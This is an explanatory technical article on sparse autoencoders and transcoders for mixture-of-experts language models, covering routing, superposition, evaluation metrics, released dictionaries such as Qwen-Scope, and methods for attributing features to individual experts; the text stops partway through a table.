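# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for mixture-of-experts language models

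## How mixture-of-experts layers and sparse dictionaries work

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model that runs only a small part of itself on each token. At each MoE layer, a router picks a few small networks, called experts, from a larger pool. Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now MoE models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking, based on blind votes by human raters, in which seven open-weight MoE models stand above the best open-weight dense model (one that runs all its parameters on every token).

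Sparse dictionaries help researchers find out what goes on inside a language model. The model's intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from tens of thousands, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The two common kinds are the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers were using SAEs on models with billions of parameters, but most of that work concerned dense models. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has more places where a dictionary could go than a dense layer, and its split into experts might already do some of what a dictionary does.

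### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write this as

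$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{MLP}}$$

The running total $r$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises it and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of individual components.

The MLPs in question here are gated, in a form called SwiGLU. For an input $x$ (the residual stream after normalisation),

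$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Each entry $h_i$ is a neuron. A neuron has two directions that it reads, its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and its row of $W_{\text{up}}$, and one direction that it writes, its column $w_i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The MLP's output is therefore just $\sum_i h_i w_i$. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones, so the gate row works like a soft switch while the up row sets the size and usually the sign. A gated neuron can push the stream along $w_i$ or against it.

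### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer puts $N$ of these MLPs where a dense model has one. Call each of them a model expert, since some dictionaries have "experts" of their own. For each token the layer does the following:

1. The router, a single learned matrix, turns $x$ into $N$ scores, $s = W_r x$.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $\mathcal{T}$.
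3. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns scores into positive gate weights $g_j$.
4. Each selected expert computes its output $u_j = E_j(x)$, and the layer adds these up:

$$y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j\, u_j$$

The experts outside $\mathcal{T}$ do not run, so they contribute nothing to the output. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters while leaving the compute per token roughly unchanged. For example, Mixtral 8x7B, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

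Models differ in the order of steps 2 and 3. OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model described in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies the softmax to all the experts' scores and then selects $k$ experts. Mixtral selects first and applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores. The gpt-oss models do the same, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k = 2$, applying the softmax first gives gate weights of 0.64 and 0.24, while selecting first gives 0.73 and 0.27. The ratio between the two weights is the same, but they sum to one only when selection comes first. In OLMoE their sum varies from token to token, which can change the scale of $y$, and this variation carries over into the training data for any dictionary trained on $y$.

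Top-$k$ selection also makes the layer discontinuous, unlike a dense MLP. When two scores near the cut-off swap order, one expert drops out and another replaces it with a non-zero weight, so $y$ can jump even if $x$ barely changes.

Some MoE layers add a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router selects. In the simplest form its output joins the sum:

$$y = u_{\text{shared}} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j\, u_j$$

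The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) argues that a shared expert can serve many tasks, leaving the routed experts free for particular situations. The evidence for this is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective. Qwen3 leaves them out, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3.5 has one again.

The six models below supply nearly all the evidence on dictionaries for MoE layers. Most of the figures come from the developers' own reports. Google DeepMind's report gives parameter counts for Gemma 4 26B-A4B but no expert counts; those are in Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, who trained dictionaries on the model. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the expert counts come from the model card that AxionML published with its compressed version, and *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026), a study of routing patterns, lists the same 256 routed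 experts with eight selected. (In names such as "35B-A3B" the first number is the total parameter count and the second the active one, both rounded.)

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts run per token | Share run | Shared expert | Source for expert counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B / 13B | 8 | 2 | 25% | none | Jiang and colleagues |
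| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9B / 1.3B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | none | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B / 3.6B | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | none | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none | Qwen Team |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B / 3.8B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | one | Bistras and Johnson |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | one | AxionML |

Experts also differ a lot in size across models. Each Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and writes to a residual stream of width 4,096. Newer designs use many small experts because this allows more combinations with the same number of parameters. There are 28 ways to choose 2 experts from 8, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 from 128. A Gemma 4 expert has only 704 neurons and writes to a stream of width 2,816. Bistras and Johnson point out that all of such an expert's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the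 stream's dimensions.

Since each expert's output is itself a sum over neurons, the routed part of the layer can be written out one level further down. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In the notation used here,

$$y_{\text{routed}} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j \sum_i h_{j,i}\, w_{j,i}$$

so neuron $i$ of expert $j$ contributes the vector $g_j h_{j,i} w_{j,i}$. Its activation alone does not give the size of that contribution, which depends on the gate weight and the length of $w_{j,i}$ as well.

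Written this way, an MoE layer looks much like a sparse dictionary. A Gemma 4 layer has 128 × 704 = 90,112 routed neurons, each with a fixed direction, and only 5,632 of them are active on any token. But that is still far too many for a person to read, and training doesn't require each neuron to represent only one thing.

### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to a single concept monosemantic. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more if small overlaps are allowed.

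For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. But when the first and second concepts occur together, the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both concepts appear at half strength. This interference results from fitting three concepts into two dimensions.

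The first neuron takes the value $1$ for one concept and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the other two, so those two can't be distinguished from its activation alone. Together, the neurons' activations contain all the information, but it lies along directions that do not coincide with the individual neurons.

The scheme works best when concepts are rare and seldom occur together. In *RouterInterp*, a study of what makes a router choose an expert, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) summarise earlier work showing that features that rarely coincide can share neurons with little interference, while correlated features tend to be represented at right angles. Routing might reduce the need to share neurons, since each expert handles only some of the tokens. Consistent with this, Herbst and colleagues report that expert neurons are less polysemantic than those of dense MLPs.

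### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A dictionary is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone, with no list of concepts drawn up in advance. An SAE does so by learning to reconstruct the activation it reads. For an activation $a$ with $d$ entries, the TopK version, in the form that Lasy and colleagues use, computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

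and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z$ has $F$ entries, with $F$ much larger than $d$. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This number is unrelated to the $k$ experts a router selects. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, which some papers call a latent. A feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The reconstruction is an offset plus the sum of the few active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation.

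Sparsity prevents the SAE from simply copying its input. If $F$ is larger than $d$ and any number of features can be active, the SAE can pass the activation straight through and learn nothing. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, includes a dictionary with about 32,000 features for each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50 of them active at a time. A wider version has about 128,000 features, with 100 active at a time. With so few active features to reconstruct a vector of 2,048 numbers, the SAE has to learn directions that recur across a great deal of text. However, the squared error does not reward features for making sense to a person. Researchers have found that they often do, but each new dictionary needs checking.

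Large dictionaries cause two practical problems. First, some features stop activating on any token during training, and Qwen Team adds an auxiliary term to the loss to limit how many do. Second, the encoder has to score all $F$ features on every token, although nearly all of them end up at zero. To reduce this computation, some designs split the dictionary into sub-dictionaries, or dictionary experts, with a learned router of their own.

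A transcoder has almost the same equations but a different target. It reads the input $x$ of some component and predicts the component's output $y$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2^2$$

To train a transcoder, a researcher runs the language model with its weights frozen, records pairs of $x$ and $y$, and fits the transcoder to them. This task is harder than reconstruction because the transcoder has to compute $\hat y$ from $x$ alone. Its features describe a computation rather than a state, which is what an SAE's features describe. Each transcoder feature adds its decoder direction to the output to the extent that the input points along its encoder direction. A neuron works in nearly the same way, except that a gated neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results.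 This similarity raises the question of whether a transcoder has found anything new or has only rediscovered the neurons. Even a transcoder that predicts $y$ well may compute it differently from the layer.

### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the number of features active on one token. In a TopK dictionary, it is the number of features that TopK keeps, or slightly less if some of the kept values are zero. Bistras and Johnson, for example, apply a ReLU (which turns negative values into zero) before the selection, so TopK can keep zeros. Reconstruction usually improves as L0 rises, so a reconstruction score means little without the corresponding L0.

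Explained variance measures the reconstruction itself. Over a set of tokens $t$,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert a_t - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation. For a transcoder, the component's output $y$ takes the place of $a$. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that returned the mean every time would score exactly 0. A dictionary can do worse than that and go negative.

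The trouble with explained variance is that it counts every direction by how much it varies, and the model may hardly use some of the directions that vary most. Loss recovered is the usual remedy. The researcher puts the dictionary's output in place of the real activation, lets the rest of the model run, and measures the model's loss (the average penalty for the probability it gave to the true next token). Then

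$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

with $L_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when the activation is all zeros. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.5, zeroing the activation raises it to 4.5, and the dictionary's version gives 2.7. The loss recovered is then 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.9. A dictionary can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, since a small error in a direction on which later layers depend may do more damage than a large error elsewhere.

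Neither number measures whether a person can make sense of the features. Each layer has tens of thousands of them, too many for people to read through, so researchers use other language models to interpret them. They first collect passages on which a feature is strongly active. One model, the explainer, writes a short description of what these passages have in common, such as "closing brackets in LaTeX". A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in passages the explainer was not given. The better its predictions match the real activations, the higher the score. The same procedure works on anything that is active on some tokens and not on others. Herbst and colleagues apply it to whole experts, and Lasy and colleagues to a router's choices.

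A low score from this procedure can mean either that the feature responds to several unrelated things or that the explainer described a clear feature poorly. A high score can also be misleading, because it depends on which passages are chosen as negative examples. For instance, LaTeX brackets are much easier to distinguish from cooking text than from other LaTeX. The procedure also tests only whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether it explains how the feature affects the model's output.

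### Where a dictionary can attach

In an MoE model there are four main places for a dictionary, and each gives it different information.

- **The residual stream.** An SAE here reads the sum of everything that attention and all the layers so far have written, in which the latest MoE layer's output is one update among many.
- **The summed layer output.** An SAE on $y$ reads only what this one layer adds, but the experts' contributions have already merged, so no feature comes with a record of which expert produced it.
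- **Layer input to layer output.** A transcoder from $x$ to $y$ has both ends of the layer's computation and has to imitate the routing along with the experts' arithmetic, without access to the router's selection.
- **A single expert.** A dictionary here works with one expert's output $u_j$ before the summation, and only on tokens that the router sent to that expert; an SAE reconstructs $u_j$, and a transcoder predicts it from $x$.

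## Dictionaries trained on the residual stream

Most public dictionaries for MoE models are SAEs trained on the residual stream. As with a dense model, researchers run text through the model, save the residual stream after some layer, and fit the SAE to the saved vectors. Training doesn't require the router's scores or a record of which experts ran, so researchers can reuse code written for dense models.

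The residual stream was already a popular choice for dense models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which uses SAEs to study where transformers stop generalising, calls it the "main thoroughfare" for information in the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues gave two practical reasons for using it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so an SAE trained on it takes less compute to train and run. Using the stream should also help with what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a concept, so a dictionary trained on one layer's MLP would capture only part of it.

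The argument from size is much stronger for MoE models. A dense MLP usually has a few times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. A Gemma 4 26B-A4B layer has 32 times as many routed neurons as stream entries.

### Qwen-Scope

The largest release of this kind is Qwen-Scope, which Qwen Team published in May 2026. It covers seven Qwen models, five dense and two MoE. For each MoE model, Qwen Team trained two SAEs on every layer of the base version (the model before instruction training). This makes 96 SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, and 80 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40. Decode Research's list of available SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, gives their exact feature counts.

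| Dictionaries | Stream width | Features per layer | Features per stream dimension | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dense models | 2,048 to 5,120 | 32K to 80K | 16 | 50 and 100 |
| Two MoE models, narrow | 2,048 | 32K (32,768) | 16 | 50 |
| Two MoE models, wide | 2,048 | 128K (131,072) | 64 | 100 |

Qwen Team says the wide dictionaries should capture more fine-grained structure. Another reason may be that MoE models have narrow residual streams for their size, so a fixed number of features per dimension gives them small dictionaries. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 17 times as many parameters as the dense Qwen3-1.7B but the same stream width, so at 16 features per dimension both get 32,768 features. The similarly sized dense Qwen3.5-27B gets about 80,000.

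It is hard to tell from the release whether the extra width helps. The wide dictionaries also have twice the L0, so an improvement could come from either change. Qwen Team does not report explained variance or loss recovered for any dictionary.

The extra width also adds a lot of computation. One wide dictionary's encoder has 131,072 × 2,048 weights, or about 268 million, so scoring every feature at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 13 billion multiplications per token. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Running all the encoders therefore takes roughly four times as much computation as running the model. For the dense Qwen3-8B, the ratio is about 1.2. An MoE model saves computation by skipping most of its experts, but an ordinary dictionary on the stream still scores every feature.

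The training text was a sample of Qwen's in-house pretraining data. The auxiliary loss against inactive, or "dead", features had a weight of 1/32, and almost all the finished SAEs had a negligible number of them. By contrast, 65% of the roughly 34 million features in the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were dead. Qwen Team also discarded activations with extremely large norms, which destabilise training because the loss squares the error. These outliers appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence.

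Qwen Team used dense models for most of the applications it tested, including a toxicity classifier, synthetic safety data, and fine-tuning to stop a model from switching languages unexpectedly. The only application it reports for an MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, addresses endless repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. To find features linked to the problem, Qwen Team compared the first and last occurrences of each repeated token and kept the features whose activation had risen most. In Qwen3-8B, amplifying these features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. But the same features were active when the model repeated something on request, so training the model to suppress them might have damaged its ability to do so.

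Qwen Team instead used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score better than the rest of the group. Qwen Team generated one response in each group while adding a repetition feature's decoder direction $d$ to the stream at every step:

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Repetition is rare in ordinary samples, so without these examples the model gets little practice at avoiding it. In all three models tested, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, repetition fell faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement learning. The MoE model's score on MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, rose from 76.6 to 82.4, against 77.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its scores on the five other benchmarks moved by less than one point.

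This is good evidence that a feature from the residual stream of an MoE model can be useful, but weaker evidence that the SAE was necessary. The steered responses only had to be repetitive, and Qwen Team did not compare them with repetitive text made more simply, such as by copying a sentence many times.

### An early SAE on DeepSeek-R1

More than a year before Qwen-Scope, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff et al., February 2025) used an SAE to study DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer. It examined whether the router sends tokens that play the same role in a line of reasoning to the same experts.

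The SAE had 28,672 features and took as input the activations at layer 7 just before the router, so its features describe what the router and the experts receive. The data came from 100 steps of a single task in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated environment in which the model has to form and test hypotheses. The task was to tune quantum crystals to start a reactor.

One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably", "fail" and "attempt". Olson and colleagues interpreted it as uncertainty about the current strategy. They listed the five experts that the router chose most often for each of ten tokens on which the feature was active. Experts 133 and 136 each appeared in eight of the ten lists, and three others appeared in at least half. Olson and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in patterns of thought.

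The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The same ten tokens include "3", "It" and "ones", which have no obvious connection with uncertainty. Three of the five recurring experts (81, 89 and 138) also had "reactor" and "microscope" among the tokens most associated with them, so they may simply be busy throughout this task. A comparison with tokens on which the feature was inactive would help to settle this, but Olson and colleagues did not report one for the SAE. (In a separate experiment on words with two meanings, they did correct for chance overlap between experts.)

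The dataset also had only 200,000 tokens, or about seven per feature. Training ran for 30,000 steps with 4,096 activations per step, so the SAE saw each activation about 600 times. The features may therefore describe one reactor puzzle better than they describe DeepSeek-R1's activations in general.

### Other released dictionaries

*Under the hood of a reasoning model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, announced two more SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire called them the first public SAEs for a model of that scale. It also published databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly, because few independent researchers can run DeepSeek-R1.

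Andy Arditi released a set of SAEs for gpt-oss-20b in September 2025, covering several layers, including 11 and 15. Each has about 131,000 features and uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies from token to token. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lists the SAEs in its entry *gpt-oss-20b* (2025) and added automatically written labels for their features. Goodfire had published an SAE for layer 15 of the same model for a hackathon a month before Arditi's release.

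*HobbyLM* (2026) provides a much smaller example. It describes a family of MoE models built on a hobbyist's budget and includes an SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 8. The SAE has 12,288 features with an L0 of 32, was trained on 50 million tokens of web text, and explains 97.5% to 98.4% of the variance. Some of its features respond to a topic such as music, some to a group of synonyms ("ignored", "overlooked", "neglected"), and some to a fixed pattern such as "% off".

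Mixtral, one of the best-known open MoE models, appears to have no public residual-stream dictionary. Neuronpedia's autumn 2026 catalogue has none for Mixtral, OLMoE, or the Kimi and GLM models. It lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash but no SAE release for it. Nearly all the other models in the catalogue are dense.

### Very large activations and reconstruction scores

Explained variance can be badly misleading on the residual stream. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a sequence, have enormous values in a few entries of the stream. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well has a very high explained variance even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

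Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{1 - \text{EV}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs on the dense Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained.

They also tested six Qwen-Scope dictionaries, all for the dense Qwen3-8B. Qwen Team had trained these without outlier tokens, and including those tokens in the test data made the scores almost meaningless. At layer 7, the dictionary with an L0 of 50 did slightly worse than always predicting the mean. Removing about 0.8% of the tokens nearly eliminated the distortion. The dictionaries then explained 67% to 76% of the variance across the three layers tested at an L0 of 50, and 72% to 79% at an L0 of 100. These are the closest thing to published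 reconstruction scores for Qwen-Scope.

Delisle and Tan did not test an MoE model, so it isn't clear how far this applies to the MoE dictionaries. Qwen Team's filtering should have protected the training of its two MoE sets, and the team saw the outliers most often in two dense models. Anyone who scores the MoE dictionaries should still remove the outlier tokens first. The HobbyLM score should also be treated with some caution, because it isn't known how much of the variance in that model's stream lies in a single direction. If one direction held 90% of it, an SAE that explained 97.5% to 98.4% overall would be missing 16% to 25% of the rest.

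The outliers can also affect which features look important. In five of the dense models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. BatchTopK SAEs, the type that Arditi trained on gpt-oss-20b, had the same problem in the models with the strongest outliers. Leaving out the few features that point partly along the dominant direction largely fixes the ranking without retraining.

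### Features carried in from earlier layers

Even a perfect residual dictionary would leave open what the experts in a particular layer did. The stream after an MoE layer is

$$r_{\text{out}} = r_{\text{in}} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j u_j$$

with one more term if the model has a shared expert. After the 24th layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding, 24 attention updates and 24 MoE updates. The latest experts supplied one of these 49 terms. (A few newer models don't fit this formula. EasyDeL's model card for its converted version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash lists four parallel streams.)

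An SAE's encoder is linear up to the point where TopK selects features, so a feature's score splits in the same way. If $e$ is the feature's encoder direction, then apart from a constant,

$$e \cdot r_{\text{out}} = e \cdot r_{\text{in}} + e \cdot \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j\,(e \cdot u_j)$$

Suppose the three parts are 8, 0.5 and 1.5, so the feature's score is 10 and the experts that just ran account for 15% of it. The SAE outputs only the total, so its activation would be the same if the incoming stream had supplied 1.5 and the experts 8.

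A researcher who saves each term separately can calculate the split, but TopK makes it harder to interpret. If TopK keeps only features that score at least 9, the feature in this example would be inactive without the experts' 1.5, even though that is a small part of its score. Removing the experts' output would also change the other features' scores, and therefore the cut-off.

The problem matters most when someone tries to link features to experts by checking which are active on the same tokens. Suppose an early layer marks text as Python code, and a later router selects expert 12 because of this mark. A dictionary trained on the stream after the later layer will have a Python feature that is active whenever expert 12 runs. The feature caused the router to choose the expert, but someone who only saw them active together could easily conclude that the expert produced the feature. Olson and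 colleagues avoid this mistake by reading the stream before the router, when the layer's experts have not yet run. For the same reason, their features cannot show what those experts write. Lasy and colleagues use the relationship in its causal direction, predicting a router's choices from features.

Comparing the dictionaries before and after a layer is only a partial solution. Qwen Team trained each layer's SAE separately, so a researcher would have to match features across layers by the similarity of their decoder directions. Delisle and Tan found that only 44% to 68% of features had a close match between two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts. If a feature seems to appear for the first time after a layer, the model may therefore have already represented it before that layer, where the earlier SAE failed to learn it.

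## Dictionaries trained on a layer's output, and which experts produce each feature

An SAE trained on the output of a single MoE layer avoids features carried in from earlier layers, because its target is $y$, the gate-weighted sum that the layer adds to the stream. Whatever a feature responds to therefore came from the experts that just ran, although an expert can write something the stream already contained, so the feature need not be new information. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained three such SAEs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, at layers 4, 30 and 46, and used them to work out which of a layer's 128 experts produce each feature.

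Each SAE has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) features for a layer output of 2,048 dimensions. That is 512 features per dimension, compared with 64 in the wide Qwen-Scope dictionaries. TopK keeps 100 features active for each token. Each SAE was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens, or about 3,000 per feature, compared with seven per feature for the early SAE on DeepSeek-R1. The tokens came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Five-eighths were pretraining text, a quarter were chains of reasoning, and the rest were instruction data.

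Explained variance was 87.4% at layer 4, 74.9% at layer 30 and 92.4% at layer 46. Zhuo and colleagues did nearly all their interpretation at layer 30, where the dictionary leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, so their analysis excludes whatever the experts contribute to that quarter. They do not report loss recovered.

### Splitting one activation among the experts

As on the residual stream, a feature's score before TopK splits into one part for each term of the sum that the SAE reads. Here the experts' outputs are the only terms. If $e_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its bias,

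$$e_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j\,(e_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

If TopK keeps the feature, its activation equals this score, so it is exactly the sum of a constant and one number from each selected expert. A transcoder's activations don't split this way, because its encoder reads the layer's input, which none of the layer's experts produced.

The same idea had already worked for attention. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split each feature's score over attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They could also measure how strongly each head wrote a feature without running the model on any text. Their SAE read the heads' outputs laid end to end, so each decoder direction had a separate block for each head, and they could use the block's vector length as the measure. This second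 method doesn't work for MoE layers because all experts write to the same 2,048 coordinates, which leaves no separate block for each expert. A researcher has to run the model to find out how much each expert contributed.

Take a token for which the router selects three experts (Qwen3 would select eight), and a feature with a bias of −0.3:

| Expert | Gate weight $g_j$ | $e_i \cdot u_j$ | Contribution | Positive part | Share |
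|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 87% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13% |
| C | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The contributions add up to 1.9, and the bias reduces the activation to 1.6. Zhuo and colleagues keep only the positive contributions, which total 2.3, and divide each by that total. Expert A's share is 2.0 / 2.3, or 87%. The shares measure each expert's part in raising the activation, so they leave out the bias and expert C, which both lowered it.

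### From single tokens to dominant sets

In symbols, the positive contribution of expert $j$ to feature $i$ on token $t$, and its share, are

$$c_{j,i}(t) = \max\big(0,\; g_j(t)\; e_i \cdot u_j(t)\big), \qquad C_{j,i}(t) = \frac{c_{j,i}(t)}{\sum_{j'} c_{j',i}(t)}$$

An expert that did not run has a share of zero. Zhuo and colleagues average the shares over a separate set of 1.5 billion tokens, then rescale them so that each feature's shares add up to one. They call the result, $s(j,i)$, the contribution fraction. Their formula also averages over tokens on which the feature is inactive, but the rescaling cancels the effect of those tokens, so the contribution fraction is the expert's average share over the tokens on which the feature is active. With 100 active features per token, each feature's average covers roughly 140,000 tokens.

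An expert dominates a feature if its contribution fraction is at least 0.2, and the features it dominates form its dominant set. This threshold is low enough that an expert can dominate a feature while contributing nothing on most of the feature's tokens. For example, if an expert supplies 87% of a feature whenever it runs, but the router selects it on only a quarter of the feature's tokens, its contribution fraction is about 0.22. Up to five experts can dominate the same feature. Zhuo and colleagues justify the threshold by comparing it with 1/128, or about 0.008, the fraction each expert would have if all contributed equally. They don't report results for any other threshold.

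The average also gives tokens where the feature is barely active the same weight as tokens where it is most active.

### How concentrated are the contributions?

Each contribution includes a gate weight as a factor, so uneven contributions might just reflect the unevenness of the gate weights. To check this, Zhuo and colleagues sorted the eight gate weights on each token from largest to smallest and averaged them by position. They did the same for the eight shares of every active feature. At layer 30, the largest gate weight averages 0.231 and the largest share 0.512. The other two layers have profiles of the same shape.

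This shows that the gates are not the whole explanation. It's much weaker evidence that experts have features of their own, because sorting makes any set of uneven numbers look concentrated. If eight experts had equal gate weights and their contributions to a feature were independent draws from an exponential distribution, which gives many small values and a few large ones, the largest share would average well above an equal share of 0.125, even though no expert specialized in any feature.

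Dividing exponential draws by their total is equivalent to breaking a stick at seven random points and looking at the lengths of the pieces. Gibb, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Roles Affect Diversity-Succession Relationships for Boreal Beetles*, used this model as a baseline for how unevenly beetles divide among species, and give the formula. With $S$ pieces, the expected share of the $r$-th largest is

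$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{x=r}^{S} \frac{1}{x}$$

which for $S = 8$ gives 0.34 for the largest. The last column below applies the formula for comparison; it is not a result from Zhuo and colleagues.

| Position, largest first | Gate weight, layer 30 | Share of contribution, layer 30 | Random shares with equal gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.231 | 0.512 | 0.340 |
| 2nd | 0.169 | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| 3rd | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.152 |
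| 8th | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

So 0.512 should be compared with about 0.34, or probably slightly more, because dropping negative contributions leaves fewer experts to share the total. Zhuo and colleagues call this effect mild, since on average it removes only 1.29 of the eight experts at layer 30 (2.09 at layer 4 and 1.64 at layer 46). In the random model, the top share rises to 0.37 with seven experts left and 0.41 with six. Unequal gates would raise it further.

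There is also a selection effect, because TopK keeps only about one feature in 10,000, so a feature is active only when its score is unusually high. If contributions have a heavier tail than the exponential, an unusually high total will mostly come from one very large term, whichever expert supplies it. Nobody seems to have measured the tail. Some of the gap between 0.34 and 0.512 probably reflects real preferences, but the rank profile can't show how much.

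### Do the same experts come back?

The profile also doesn't record which expert ranks first, so it would look the same if a different expert ranked first every time. The contribution fraction is better evidence because it measures each expert separately across the whole corpus. If the same eight experts ran whenever a feature was active, but their shares were reshuffled from token to token, each would average 0.125 and none would reach 0.2. If the eight experts also changed, the averages would be even lower.

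In fact, most features have an expert above the threshold:

| Experts that dominate the feature | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
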